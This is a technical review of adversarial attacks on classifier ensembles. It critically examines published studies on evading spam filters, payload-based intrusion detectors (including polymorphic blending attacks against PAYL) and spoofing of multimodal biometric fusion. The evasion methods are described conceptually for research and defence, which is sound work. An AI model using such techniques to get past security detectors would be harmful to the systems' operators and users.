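Biggio and colleagues tried the idea on SpamAssassin with the TREC 2007 collection, which contains 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages that one mail server received between April and July 2007. They trained SpamAssassin's text classifier on the first 10,000 messages and used the other 65,419 as test data. Of SpamAssassin's tests, 619 fired on at least one message. The researchers divided these into a first group of 119 and five groups of 100, and added one group at a time.

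They wanted to add the tests in the order the developers had written them, to imitate the filter's real history. The documentation did not give the dates, so they used alphabetical order, except that they put the text classifier's nine tests in the first group.

The simulated spammer gained either 1 or 5 units for each delivered message and lost one unit for each point by which she changed a message's score, so she would disguise only messages within about 1 or 5 points of the threshold. After adding each group of tests, Biggio and colleagues measured how both sides fared when the spammer did nothing, when she used her best response to the current tests, and when she used her best response to the previous ones.

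Without an attack, the filter's average result improved with each added group of tests except the fifth, which raised the total from 419 to 519. Against the spammer's best response, the filter did worse at every step than without an attack, but it still improved as it gained tests, and the spammer gained less and less from disguising her messages. Once the filter had more than 319 tests, a spammer who reused the previous round's disguises did worse than if she had sent her messages unaltered, because the changes counted against her but no longer got the messages through.

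These results count both missed spam and false alarms, with false alarms weighted ten times as heavily, so a filter that just blocked more e-mail would not have scored well. This is some evidence that the new tests added real information. The results are weaker evidence about attacks, because the simulation changed the tests' outputs directly instead of rewriting e-mails, and it let the spammer change any output. It also assumed that each point of score takes one unit of effort to remove, so a rise in scores was bound to appear as a rise in the effort needed to evade the filter.

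### Splitting the features under an OR rule

The same chapter reports a more direct test of whether an attacker has to defeat several members. Biggio and colleagues held the features fixed instead of adding more, and compared two ways of using them. In one, a single linear classifier received all the features. In the other, each linear member of an ensemble received a separate part of them, and the OR rule combined the members' labels.

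For this comparison, they defined hardness of evasion as the average, over all malicious inputs, of the smallest number of features the attacker has to change to get each input past the system. An input that the system already misses counts as zero. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the system, can switch off any feature that signals malice, and spends the same effort on each.

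The attacker starts with the features that have the largest weights, as she would against any linear filter, but she has to do this separately for every ensemble member that flags the message.

In the experiment, 549 SpamAssassin tests served as features. Each ensemble had 3 or 11 members. One member was the text classifier, and the rest were linear classifiers that each used a random share of the other tests. Biggio and colleagues trained each linear classifier on 2,000 e-mails, tested it on 55,419 others, and repeated the procedure five times. After the attacker switched off at most one feature per message, the monolithic classifier missed about 70% of the spam, while the ensembles missed between about 35% and 45%.

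Splitting the features therefore helped a good deal, but the ensemble still lost more than a third of its detections to a single change, so it was hardly secure. Each feature belongs to only one member, so a single change can get a message past an OR rule only if no other member flagged it. Most of the spam that escaped this way must therefore have been flagged by just one member, and the attacker had to defeat only that member.

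The ensembles were less accurate than the monolithic classifier when nobody attacked. Biggio and colleagues measured error as 100 times the false positive rate plus the false negative rate, and the monolithic classifier did two to three times better on this measure. They described this as slightly higher accuracy, which seems to understate the difference. However, evading the ensembles required up to twice as many changes.

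### Did the thresholds decide the result?

The two designs' thresholds may not have been comparable. In the chapter, Biggio and colleagues weighted a false alarm 100 times as heavily as a missed spam when tuning the monolithic classifier, and 1,000 times as heavily when tuning the members. The stricter setting was reasonable because false alarms add up under OR. It makes each member easier to evade, so by itself it works against the ensemble. But the ensembles still had slightly more false alarms, and lowering the monolithic classifier's threshold would also have produced more false alarms and made it harder to evade.

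A companion paper from the same year gives a fairer comparison. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, used the same tests and e-mails but kept the false positive rate of every classifier below 1%:

| System | False positives | False negatives | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 |
| OR of 3 members | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 |
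| OR of 10 members | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 |

The first two systems have nearly the same false positive rate, but the three-member ensemble takes more than twice as many changes to evade. This largely resolves the concern about thresholds for that ensemble. Going from three members to ten adds little, and the larger ensemble also raises 50% more false alarms, so the extra 0.24 may come from its more aggressive setting.

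The companion paper also contains a less convincing mathematical comparison. It assumes that all features are independent and equally informative and that every weight is 1. The monolithic classifier blocks a message if it has at least t malicious features, and the ensemble blocks a message if any of its N members finds at least t′. For a message with k malicious features, the attacker needs k − t + 1 changes to evade the monolithic classifier. If every member flags the message, she needs k − N(t′ − 1) changes to evade the ensemble.

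A designer can match the second number with a monolithic classifier by setting t = N(t′ − 1) + 1. With three members and t′ = 3, t is 7. An attacker then needs three changes to get an e-mail with three malicious features for each member past either system. Any e-mail with seven or more malicious features must have at least three in some member's share, so the ensemble blocks everything the monolithic classifier does. It also blocks some mail the monolithic classifier would deliver, such as a newsletter whose only three suspicious features all belong to one member. With equal weights, the OR rule therefore gives no advantage on messages that every member flags, and it can only increase the number of false alarms.

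Biggio and colleagues nevertheless reported that the ensembles in their model were harder to evade than a monolithic classifier. They used 300 features, each present in 25% of attacks and 15% of legitimate messages, and chose the thresholds that gave the lowest classification cost. Their formulas do not seem to support the claim. For three members, and with both kinds of error weighted equally, the best thresholds are 60 features out of 300 for the monolithic classifier and 24 out of 100 for each member. With these thresholds, the attacker has to change about 16 features on average to evade the monolithic classifier but only about 9 to evade the ensemble.

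The measured advantage on real e-mail therefore probably arises because real features are very unequal, which the model leaves out. The companion paper notes that the text classifier's nine tests separate spam from legitimate mail much better than the others do. A monolithic classifier can give them large weights, and an attacker who switches off the right one then removes most of the score. In the ensemble, the text classifier is a separate member and the other members never receive its output, so they have to learn from the weaker tests. If this explanation is right, a monolithic classifier trained to spread its weights more evenly, which neither 2009 study included, might recover much of the difference.

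### Equal costs and full control

Counting changes makes sense only if the changes are about equally hard, which is doubtful for the text classifier. One misspelling can switch off a keyword test, but lowering the output of a classifier that uses every word of a message may take many. Suppose it takes ten. Consider a message that evades the monolithic classifier if the attacker changes the text classifier's output, and evades the ensemble if the attacker also switches off two ordinary tests. The counts for this message would rise from one and three to ten and twelve. The ensemble would then require only 20% more changes than the monolithic classifier, instead of three times as many.

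Lowd and Meek gave each feature its own cost and added up the costs of the features that the attacker changes. Biggio and colleagues' hardness of evasion is the special case in which every cost is 1. When costs differ, the number of members an attacker has to defeat can be a poor guide to the effort involved. Three members that a spammer can each defeat with an easy misspelling may protect less than one that depends on something the spammer can't easily do without.

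How hard it is to evade detection also depends on what the attacker can substitute for a feature. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) studies attackers who use synonyms or replace letters in words. A spammer who needs to mention her product may be unable to delete a word but able to replace it easily. The swap changes one feature, or two if the filter also has a feature for the new word. If that second feature belongs to another member, she may evade one member but be flagged by another.

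The assumption of full control favours the attacker and may hide a benefit of the OR rule. If she can't alter anything that one member examines, and that member flags her message, an OR ensemble blocks it whatever else she does. She can often still evade a monolithic classifier by removing enough of the other suspicious features to bring the total below the threshold. Biggio and colleagues assumed full control partly because it was very difficult to check which of SpamAssassin's tests a spammer could manipulate.

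In 2010 the three researchers wrote that Dalvi's model rests on unrealistic assumptions, and that their studies based on it had therefore not led to clear-cut conclusions. Those studies include the experiment with 619 tests. They still counted the comparison under the OR rule as some evidence that an ensemble can be more robust, but noted that an OR of yes-or-no outputs is not a standard way to build one. They questioned the broader claim that ensembles are robust because an attacker has to evade more than one classifier.

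### Guarantees from separate feature sets

Later work kept the separate feature sets but replaced OR with a majority vote, and examined what robustness a designer can prove. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change any b features by any amount. They split the features at random into 2b + 1 equal parts and trained a decision tree on each. In the worst case, the b changes fall in b different parts, so the other b + 1 trees receive unchanged input and still form a majority.

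This holds however much the attacker knows and however hard the changes are to make. But the unaffected trees can still be wrong. With b = 3 there are seven trees, and the attacker can affect at most three, but she can still win the vote if one of the other four already mislabels the message. The trees also become weaker as b grows. In the SpamAssassin experiment, each of seven trees would get about 78 of the 549 tests, and protection against ten changes would leave each tree with about 26. Calzavara and colleagues point out that the data must contain enough good features to make every part useful. To reduce the risk of an unlucky split, they repeat the procedure with several random splits and pool the trees, and they discard any group that is no more accurate than always guessing the more common class.

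Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, used the members' votes to calculate how many changed features each input is guaranteed to withstand. Changing one member's vote takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the rival, which reduces the gap by two, so the guarantee is half the gap, rounded down. If eleven members vote nine to two, the gap is seven and the guarantee is three features, since three changed votes leave a result of six to five. A vote of six to five has a gap of one, so its guarantee is zero.

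The guarantee also covers poisoning, because an attacker who corrupts one feature in every training example still affects only the member that uses it. On two tabular data sets, one about weather and the other called Ames, the median guarantees were 4 and 3 features, compared with 1 for the best earlier method on each. Hammoudeh and Lowd report little or no loss of accuracy, in contrast to the OR ensembles of 2009.

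A guarantee of three or four features may be plenty when each feature comes from a separate sensor and the attacker has to tamper with them one by one. It is less reassuring for e-mail, because a single edit can change several features. Misspelling "pills" could switch off a keyword test, lower the output of the text classifier and change a count of unusual words. If those three features belong to three different members, that one edit alters the input of all three.

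## Combining different views of network traffic in intrusion detection

A network connection is the sequence of packets that performs one task, such as loading a web page. It provides more varied evidence than an e-mail, whose words, header and links all arrive in one file written by the spammer. The packets have contents, the connection has a type and a duration, and other connections come before and after it. Since the early 2000s, intrusion detection researchers have given these views to different classifiers in an ensemble. In 2006, one group used several views specifically to make a detector harder to evade.

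### Known attacks and unusual traffic

Signature detectors such as Snort look for known attacks. They raise few false alarms but usually miss an attack that nobody has described yet. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet or connection differs too much from it. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags unusual legitimate traffic.

Many anomaly detectors are one-class classifiers, which learn from examples of a single class and draw a boundary around them. This suits intrusion detection because normal traffic is plentiful and examples of attacks are scarce. The designer chooses a rejection rate, which is the share of training examples left outside the boundary. With a rejection rate of 1%, the detector should flag about 1% of future legitimate traffic if normal traffic stays the same and the training examples contained few attacks.

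The type of detector determines what an attacker has to do to evade it. She can get past a signature by making her attack look different from earlier copies, but to get past an anomaly detector she has to make it look like normal traffic, which researchers call a mimicry attack.

### Three views of one connection

Much of the early work used data from the KDD Cup 1999, a contest to distinguish attacks from legitimate connections. Each record describes a simulated connection with 41 features. Nine are intrinsic features, such as the connection's duration and protocol. Thirteen are content features, which describe the data inside the packets, including error messages and attempts to gain administrator access. The other 19 are traffic features, which describe similar recent connections, such as how many went to the same machine within a set time.

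Suppose an attacker is guessing passwords on a server. Each attempt has an ordinary duration and protocol, but the content features record failed log-ins and the traffic features record many connections to one machine. Changing what her packets contain does not affect the traffic features. To change those, she has to slow down or spread her guesses over more machines. An ensemble with a classifier for each view can therefore force her to make two unrelated changes, if its fusion rule lets either the content or the traffic classifier raise the alarm.

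*Fusion of multiple classifiers for intrusion detection in computer networks* (Giacinto, Roli and Didaci, 2003) compared five ways of fusing classifiers' decisions. In a tutorial the same year, Roli showed his group's layout, in which several classifiers handle each of the three feature groups and a fusion function labels the connection as normal or as a type of attack. He reported that ensembles improved both the false alarm rate and detection, particularly of unknown attacks, but the tutorial gives no error rates.

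### One member for each known attack

In *Network Intrusion Detection by Combining One-Class Classifiers*, Giacinto, Perdisci and Roli (2005) published error rates for an ensemble of classifiers. They trained each one on examples of a single known attack, hoping that it would also recognise new variants. They discarded seven of the 21 classifiers because these gave high scores to normal traffic or to other kinds of attack, mostly for lack of training examples.

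The basic fusion rule took the highest of the remaining 14 scores and labeled the connection normal if that score was below 0.5, which is in effect an OR rule. The researchers then made the rule stricter for one class of attack, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, by requiring more than six of the 14 members to score the connection above 0.5.

| System | False alarms | Missed attacks | New types of attack detected | Average cost |
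|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 0.11% | 6.59% | 7.03% | 0.2331 |
| Ensemble, first version | 6.03% | 1.42% | 80.69% | 0.2487 |
| Ensemble, stricter version | 1.54% | 6.11% | 20.70% | 0.2635 |

The first version caught about 80% of attacks of types that were missing from the training data, while the contest winner caught about 7%. But the reported false alarm rates are misleadingly low, because they appear to be percentages of all test connections, only about a fifth of which are legitimate. As a share of legitimate connections, the first version's false alarm rate is about 31% and the stricter version's is about 8%. A detector that flags almost a third of legitimate traffic will catch many new attacks simply because it flags so many connections.

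Requiring more members to agree cut both false alarms and the detection of new attacks to a quarter of their previous levels. Both versions had a higher cost than the contest winner, even though the contest's cost table favours detection, assigning up to 4 for a missed attack and at most 2 for a false alarm. Giacinto and colleagues also adjusted the rules after examining their first results. If those results came from the test data, the reported figures overstate the ensemble's performance.

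### A separate threshold for each service

Normal web traffic differs from normal mail or file transfers, so an anomaly detector with one model of all traffic has to draw a boundary wide enough for every service. *Intrusion detection in computer networks by a modular ensemble of one-class classifiers* (Giacinto, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) used a separate module for each group of similar services, with its own model and threshold.

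Suppose, with made-up numbers, that normal web connections rarely have an anomaly score above 3, while normal file transfers often reach 5. A shared threshold of 6 keeps false alarms low for both but misses a web attack that scores 4. Separate thresholds of 3 for the web and 6 for file transfers would catch that attack and still keep false alarms low. To get the most detections from a fixed number of false alarms, the designer should adjust the thresholds until allowing one more false alarm would add the same number of detections in every module.

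Giacinto and colleagues reported a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate on the KDD Cup data. Their design suits varied traffic, but dividing traffic by service does not force an attacker to defeat more members of the ensemble, because only the web module analyzes a web attack. An attacker who can choose between services can also pick the one with the loosest threshold.

### What the contest data cannot test

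The KDD Cup data make all these results hard to interpret. The connections are simulated, and a few attacks dominate them. Giacinto and colleagues reduced their 2005 training set from 492,017 records to 107,701 by removing records of just two flooding attacks, Smurf and Neptune. A system can score well on such data by recognising a few very common attacks. In *KDD-CUP-99 Results*, Elkan (1999) also reported a problem with the labels of the test data.

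The test set contains types of attack that are missing from the training set, which makes it more demanding than ordinary cross-validation. But, as with old spam, nobody designed these attacks to evade the ensembles being tested. The same is true of any fixed recording, including newer collections such as CIC-IDS2017, which contain more recent attacks.

### PAYL and the attack that imitates normal traffic

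PAYL, a detector from Columbia University, examines only the payload, the data part of each packet. A byte has 256 possible values, and PAYL measures how often each occurs. During training it records the mean frequency φ and the standard deviation σ of each value in normal traffic. It then measures how far a new payload, with frequencies z, is from normal:

distance = |z₁ − φ₁| / (σ₁ + α) + … + |z₂₅₆ − φ₂₅₆| / (σ₂₅₆ + α)

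The small constant α prevents division by zero. PAYL raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Suppose the letter "e" makes up 6% of a normal request on average, with a standard deviation of 1%. With α at 0.001, a payload in which only 2% of bytes are "e" adds about 3.6 to the distance. A byte that never occurs in normal requests has a mean and standard deviation of zero, so it adds 20 if it makes up 2% of the payload. PAYL is therefore very sensitive to the unusual bytes in machine code.

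This helps against polymorphic attacks, which encrypt their code differently for each victim so that no fixed signature matches. The encrypted code still contains bytes that are rare in web requests. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues described how to remove this sign of an attack.

The attacker first records some of the traffic to her target and estimates how often each byte, or each pair of adjacent bytes, occurs. She then substitutes the bytes of her code one for one, replacing those frequent in the attack with those frequent in normal traffic. Padding corrects some of the remaining differences, and a small decoder in the packet restores the code once it arrives. The resulting payload has nearly normal frequencies and still exploits the target's vulnerability.

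A version of PAYL that counts adjacent pairs of bytes has 65,536 features instead of 256 and records something about the order of the bytes. But an attacker who imitates the pair frequencies can evade both versions, because pair counts determine single-byte counts. Every byte except the last begins exactly one pair, so the number of pairs that begin with "e" is, to within one, the number of times "e" occurs. An ensemble of the two versions would therefore be almost no harder to evade than the pair version alone.

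### Counting pairs of bytes at several distances

Perdisci, Gu and Lee (2006), in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, looked for views that do not determine each other in this way. Each of the 11 members of their ensemble counts pairs of bytes with a fixed number of bytes, ν, between them. The value of ν is different for each member and ranges from 0, for adjacent bytes, to 10.

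An attacker can match every adjacent byte pair in normal traffic and still fail to match the pairs that are one byte further apart. For example, the strings ABACA and ACABA both contain the adjacent pairs AB, BA, AC and CA once each, so an ensemble member with ν = 0 gets the same features from both. If we skip one byte between the two in each pair, the first string contains BC and the second contains CB.

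The frequencies of longer strings determine the frequencies of byte pairs at all shorter distances. The frequency of a pair at distance ν is the total frequency of all strings of ν + 2 bytes that begin with its first byte and end with its second. Counting those strings directly is impractical, since there are almost 17 million possible strings of just three bytes. Eleven sets of pair counts capture part of the same information with 65,536 features each. Perdisci and colleagues found that in normal web requests, a byte shared on average more than half its information with another byte about ten positions away, so the more distant pairs are informative too.

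They then clustered each member's 65,536 pairs into 10 to 160 groups and used the total frequency of each group as a feature. They kept pairs that never occurred in training because these might be the clearest sign of an attack. They had no attacks to learn from, so they assumed that every pair is equally common in attacks. Under that assumption, the clustering in effect groups pairs that are about equally common in normal traffic.

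Each member is a one-class support vector machine, which keeps some of the training payloads as reference examples x₁, …, xₘ and accepts a new payload z as normal if

a₁K(x₁, z) + … + aₘK(xₘ, z) ≥ ρ

Here K measures the similarity of two payloads. It equals 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Training sets the weights a and the threshold ρ. The ensemble raises an alarm if at least six of its 11 members reject the payload.

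### Results against PAYL

Perdisci and colleagues trained the detectors on one day of requests to a university web server (384,389 packets) and measured false positives on the next four days (1,315,433 packets). They tested detection on 18 attacks, which totalled 126 packets. Ten of the attacks came from the internet. The other eight were an attack on Windows Media Services, six polymorphic versions of it and one blending version. They counted an attack as detected if the detector flagged at least one of its packets.

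| Detector | False positives | Attack packets detected | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-byte PAYL | 0.15% | 69.1% | 17 of 18 |
| One-byte PAYL | 5.70% | 73.8% | 18 of 18 |
| Two-byte PAYL | 0.018% | 96.0% | 17 of 18 |
| Two-byte PAYL | 1.23% | 97.6% | 17 of 18 |
| Ensemble | 0.004% | 68.5% | 17 of 18 |
| Ensemble | 0.075% | 79.0% | 17 of 18 |
| Ensemble | 0.49% | 99.2% | 18 of 18 |

One-byte PAYL detected the blending attack only at false positive rates of 4.02% or higher, which the researchers called intolerably high. Two-byte PAYL missed it even at 11.3%, while the ensemble detected it at 0.49%.

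Two-byte PAYL did better than the ensemble at lower false positive rates. It detected 96% of attack packets at a false positive rate of 0.018%, while the ensemble detected 79% at four times that rate. At a false positive rate of 1.23%, two-byte PAYL missed only the three packets of the blending attack, out of 126 attack packets, so the ensemble's advantage in attacks detected depends entirely on that one attack.

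Another result makes it doubtful that the ensemble produced that advantage. A single classifier that clustered pairs of adjacent bytes into ten groups before applying PAYL's distance caught all 18 attacks, including the blending attack, with about 0.1% false positives, a fifth of the ensemble's rate. It also had a higher overall detection score (0.9965 compared with 0.9892, where 1 is perfect). It differed from two-byte PAYL mainly in the clustering. The blend may have left many rare pairs slightly too common, and adding their frequencies would make such small excesses easier to detect.

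Voting itself improved accuracy very little. The best single support vector machine scored 0.9887, almost the same as the ensemble. When Perdisci and colleagues combined 11 classifiers that used PAYL's distance, the best combination scored 0.9758, well below the best single one. They suggested that these classifiers were not diverse enough.

The support vector machines also tended to wrongly reject the same legitimate packets, even though they counted pairs at different distances. To reach 0.49% false positives, the researchers had set each of the 11 machines to reject 1% of its training packets. If each machine had wrongly rejected 1% of packets independently, a majority of at least six would have done so together on only about one packet in two billion.

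### A blending attack built for PAYL

Perdisci and colleagues argued that the single classifier's good result did not make it secure, because an attacker could easily adapt the blending attack to it. They did not build such an adapted attack for either the single classifier or the ensemble. In the slides for their talk, they describe the blending attack as "trained to evade" one-byte and two-byte PAYL, so it was adaptive against PAYL but tested only whether the attack would transfer to the ensemble.

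The ensemble passed that test only at higher false positive rates. At a rate of 0.075%, an attack built for another detector still evaded the ensemble's vote. An attack designed for the ensemble itself could presumably do better, but the experiment did not measure how much better.

The paper estimates that such an attacker would need to imitate the frequencies of seven-byte strings. This length follows from the fusion rule, because seven-byte frequencies determine the pair frequencies for every ν from 0 to 5, and those six members are a majority of the 11. A version of PAYL that counted seven-byte strings would need 256⁷ features, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is impractical. On this argument, the ensemble gives the same protection with a practical amount of computation.

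But the attacker does not need to imitate seven-byte strings. She can directly match the pair frequencies of six members, which is 6 × 65,536, or about 393,000, numbers. If she knows how the designer clustered the pairs, she only has to match the group totals, which is 240 numbers with 40 groups per member, as in the table's ensemble. She can also choose the six members that are easiest to fool. According to the slides, which mention this direct route, the attacker would have to evade at least half of the models at the same time. That claim is more defensible than the one about seven-byte strings, but it does not show how hard the task is.

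*Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) proves that finding the blend that best matches normal traffic is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This does not prevent evasion, because the attacker only needs a blend that enough members accept. The paper also shows how to translate the problem into standard forms, for which good solvers can find a nearly optimal blend. The blending attack in the 2006 experiment came from a simpler method that makes one substitution at a time and becomes less effective as the strings grow longer. Using a solver against all six members would have been a much more demanding test.

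### McPAD and the cost of false alarms

In *McPAD*, Perdisci, Ariu and colleagues (2009) developed the design further, with much more emphasis on false alarms. They argued that a detector may need a false positive rate of 0.001% or lower because attacks are rare. If one packet in 100,000 belongs to an attack and a detector catches every attack, only about one alarm in 490 is real at a false positive rate of 0.49%, compared with about half at 0.001%.

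The 2006 ensemble was far from this target when it caught the blending attack. Its false positive rate of 0.49% amounts to about 1,600 false alarms a day for a single web server over the four days of test traffic. At the strictest setting in the table, the number falls to about 12 a day, but the ensemble misses the blending attack.

McPAD keeps the pair counts and the one-class support vector machines. Lecture slides from Stanford University list five fusion rules for it: minimum, maximum, mean, product and majority vote. The first four can use each machine's weighted similarity as its score because, after rescaling, it estimates how common similar payloads are in normal traffic.

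Raising an alarm when the lowest normality score is below a threshold works like the OR rule. A blending attacker has to evade all 11 members instead of six, but the members' false alarms add up, which is a serious drawback when the target false alarm rate is 0.001%.

The researchers tested McPAD on general attacks, attacks that carry machine code, polymorphic attacks and blending attacks. They reported that it was very accurate against attacks carrying machine code, even polymorphic ones, at very low false positive rates. For blending attacks they claimed only a relatively high detection rate "in some cases". This conclusion is more cautious than in 2006, and it implies that other blending attacks often went undetected at low false positive rates.

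Some later ensemble detectors use adversarial training, in which the designer generates manipulated attacks and adds them to the training data. This partly addresses the problem, because the member classifiers no longer learn only from attackers who were unaware of them. But it prepares them mainly for manipulations the designer thought of. If the training attacks all add padding, for example, an attacker who splits her code across several packets may still evade the ensemble.

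## Whether one fake trait defeats a biometric system that checks several

An impostor can sometimes get past a multimodal biometric system, which checks several traits, by faking only one of them. The faked face or fingerprint has to resemble one particular person's, whereas a network attack can evade an anomaly detector by resembling almost any kind of normal traffic.

### Match scores and zero-effort impostors

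In verification, a user claims an identity and presents the requested traits. Each trait has its own member of the ensemble, called a matcher. The matcher compares the new sample with a template, the stored record for the claimed identity, and outputs a match score that rises with the similarity between the two. A fusion rule combines the scores, and the system accepts the user if the result reaches a threshold.

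The scores usually need normalisation first. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, combined a face matcher whose scores run from 0 to 1 with a fingerprint matcher whose scores run from 0 to 990. If he had simply added them, the face would hardly have counted. Min-max normalisation replaces a score s with

(s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

so a fingerprint score of 198 becomes 0.2. A single freakishly high score in the training data squeezes all the others towards zero. Akhtar used an S-shaped function, the hyperbolic tangent, which is less sensitive to such extremes.

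A false acceptance lets an impostor in, and a false rejection turns a genuine user away. To measure false acceptance, designers usually compare each person's traits with other people's templates. A public set of scores from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers 517 people, which gives 517 genuine comparisons and 517 × 516 = 266,772 impostor comparisons. These impostors are called zero-effort because they present only their own traits and do not try to fool the system. A false acceptance rate of 0.1% measured this way can greatly underestimate the rate for impostors who do try.

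### Why one good fake can be enough

In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues cite the *Handbook of Multibiometrics* (Ross, Nandakumar and Jain, 2006) for the claim that an impostor must fake all the traits simultaneously to defeat a multimodal system. They call this an intuitive argument that is not supported by theory or experiment.

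One fake trait can defeat a system that adds its match scores. Suppose a system adds the face and fingerprint scores and accepts totals of at least 1.0. An impostor who scores 0.3 on the face and 0.2 on the fingerprint has a total of 0.5, so the system rejects her. If she holds up a photograph of the genuine user and scores 0.9 on the face, her total is 1.1 and the system accepts her, even though her fingerprint score is still 0.2.

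The system could instead require a minimum score on each trait, for example 0.5. She would then fail because her fingerprint score is only 0.2. But a genuine user who scores 0.95 on the face and 0.4 on a dry finger would also fail, even though the total of 1.35 easily satisfies the sum rule. The matchers' false rejections add up under this rule, as false alarms do under the OR rule.

Even this stricter rule gives much less protection against an impostor with one good fake. Suppose each matcher accepts 3.2% of zero-effort impostors, so the pair accepts about 0.1%. If an impostor's fake face passes as often as the genuine user's, she needs only a false match on her fingerprint, and the system accepts her about 3% of the time. To keep her chance to 0.1%, the designer would have to set each matcher as strictly as if it worked alone, which would turn away still more genuine users.

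### Likelihood ratio fusion under attack

In biometrics, the likelihood ratio test usually multiplies together one ratio from each matcher. Each ratio is how many times more often genuine users get a particular score than impostors do. A high score on an accurate matcher can have a very large ratio, because zero-effort impostors almost never reach it.

Suppose an impostor presents a convincing fake face, such as a photograph, with a ratio of 10,000, and her own fingerprint, with a ratio of 1/20. The product is 500, so the test treats her as far more typical of a genuine user than of an impostor. The test is optimal against the impostors in its training data, but none of those impostors used a fake face.

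*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) studies what happens when an impostor successfully spoofs one trait. It proposes two fusion rules that take into account how hard each matcher is to spoof and the sample's quality. One uses fuzzy logic, which turns rules of thumb about "high" and "low" values into a score. The other extends the likelihood ratio to account for impostors who use fakes.

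The extended rule assumes that a successful spoof scores exactly like the genuine trait. If r₁ is the face's ordinary ratio and r₂ the fingerprint's, and sample quality is left aside, it computes

r₁r₂ / (A·r₁ + B·r₂ + C·r₁r₂ + D)

Here A is the share of impostors who successfully fake only the face, B the share who successfully fake only the fingerprint, C the share who manage both, and D the share who manage neither. Without spoofing, D is 1, the others are 0, and the formula gives the ordinary product.

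The conference paper *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009) assumes that 1% of impostors attempt a spoof and that they choose the face, the fingerprint or both equally often. It also assumes that a fake face succeeds 70% of the time and a fake fingerprint 30% of the time. Under these assumptions, only the face spoof succeeds for about 0.40% of impostors, only the fingerprint spoof for 0.13% and both for 0.07%. No spoof succeeds for the remaining 99.40%, most of whom never attempt one.

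These small numbers limit each matcher's influence. The face's ratio, however large, can multiply the fingerprint's ratio by at most 1/A, or about 250. The impostor's result falls from 500 to about 12. A genuine user on a bad day might have ratios of 100 and 4. The ordinary rule gives him 400, less than the impostor's 500, so no threshold can accept him and reject the impostor. The extended rule gives him about 239, well above the impostor's 12.

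Ling and colleagues tested the rules by randomly pairing faces and fingerprints from two public collections, using 40 people for training and 60 for testing, and averaged ten runs. To simulate a perfect spoof, they gave each impostor a genuine sample of the target's face. At thresholds that accept 0.1% of zero-effort impostors, the ordinary likelihood ratio accepted 42.99% of the spoofers, the fuzzy rule 4.71% and the extended rule 4.33%. Despite this roughly tenfold improvement, a spoofer was still over 40 times as likely to get in as a zero-effort impostor. The ordinary rules were also more accurate when nobody attacked.

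The extended rule needs probabilities that ordinary training data do not provide. Ling and colleagues set the difficulty of spoofing each matcher by hand. In *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, the slides for a later talk, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledged that such ratings had so far been subjective or had required tests with real spoofs. They proposed a measure based partly on how long a spoof takes to make. In *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011) used a model of how attacks change the data to generalise the approach to other classifiers, and tried it on spam as well as biometrics.

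### The most accurate matcher is the best one to fake

In a 2014 study of security evaluation, Biggio and colleagues applied the ordinary likelihood ratio to NIST's face and fingerprint scores. They chose a threshold at which the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of zero-effort impostors. They then simulated perfect fakes by replacing one of an impostor's two scores with a genuine user's. The false acceptance rate rose to about 10% with a fake face and about 70% with a fake fingerprint.

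Akhtar ran the same kind of simulation on other data, so there are three experiments with the same fusion rule, the same 0.1% starting point and perfect fakes:

| Experiment | Fake face accepted | Fake fingerprint accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 43% | no figure at this threshold |
| Biggio and colleagues | about 10% | about 70% |
| Akhtar | 0.17% | 92% |

A fake face ranges from almost harmless to successful nearly half the time, and differences between the matchers probably explain most of this range. In Akhtar's data, genuine users and impostors often got similar face scores, so the rule gave little weight to any face score and a perfect fake helped the attacker very little. His fingerprint matcher separated the two groups well, so the rule gave its scores heavy weight, and an impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint nearly always got in. Akhtar and colleagues also found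 that spoofing did the most damage in the NIST scores through the matcher whose genuine and impostor scores overlapped least.

Biggio and colleagues' figures do not quite support their conclusion that a system which one fake can evade is no more secure than each of its individual classifiers. A system that checks only the face, with a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, would also accept 90% of perfect fake faces, whereas the combined system accepted 10%. For fingerprints the improvement is much smaller, from 90% to 70%. A photograph cannot fool a fingerprint reader, so adding a face matcher makes the system less secure against an attacker who can fake only a face. Whether a second trait improves security therefore depends on which traits the attacker can fake. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), which simulated attacks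 on sum, product and Bayes fusion, likewise reports that combined systems are generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers.

### How good a fake has to be

All of those simulations assume that a fake scores exactly like the real trait. Akhtar and colleagues replaced this assumption with a sliding scale, which they called fake strength. At strength f, the mean score of the fakes is

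f × (genuine mean) + (1 − f) × (impostor mean)

and the standard deviation shifts in the same way. A strength of 0 means that the fake does no better than the impostor's own trait, and a strength of 1 means that it is perfect.

They applied this to pairs of NIST matchers. In one pair, with a threshold that accepted 1% of zero-effort impostors, the system accepted more than half of the spoofers once the strength of their fake fingerprints exceeded 0.15. Fake faces raised the acceptance rate more gradually, but it eventually exceeded 10% in every pair.

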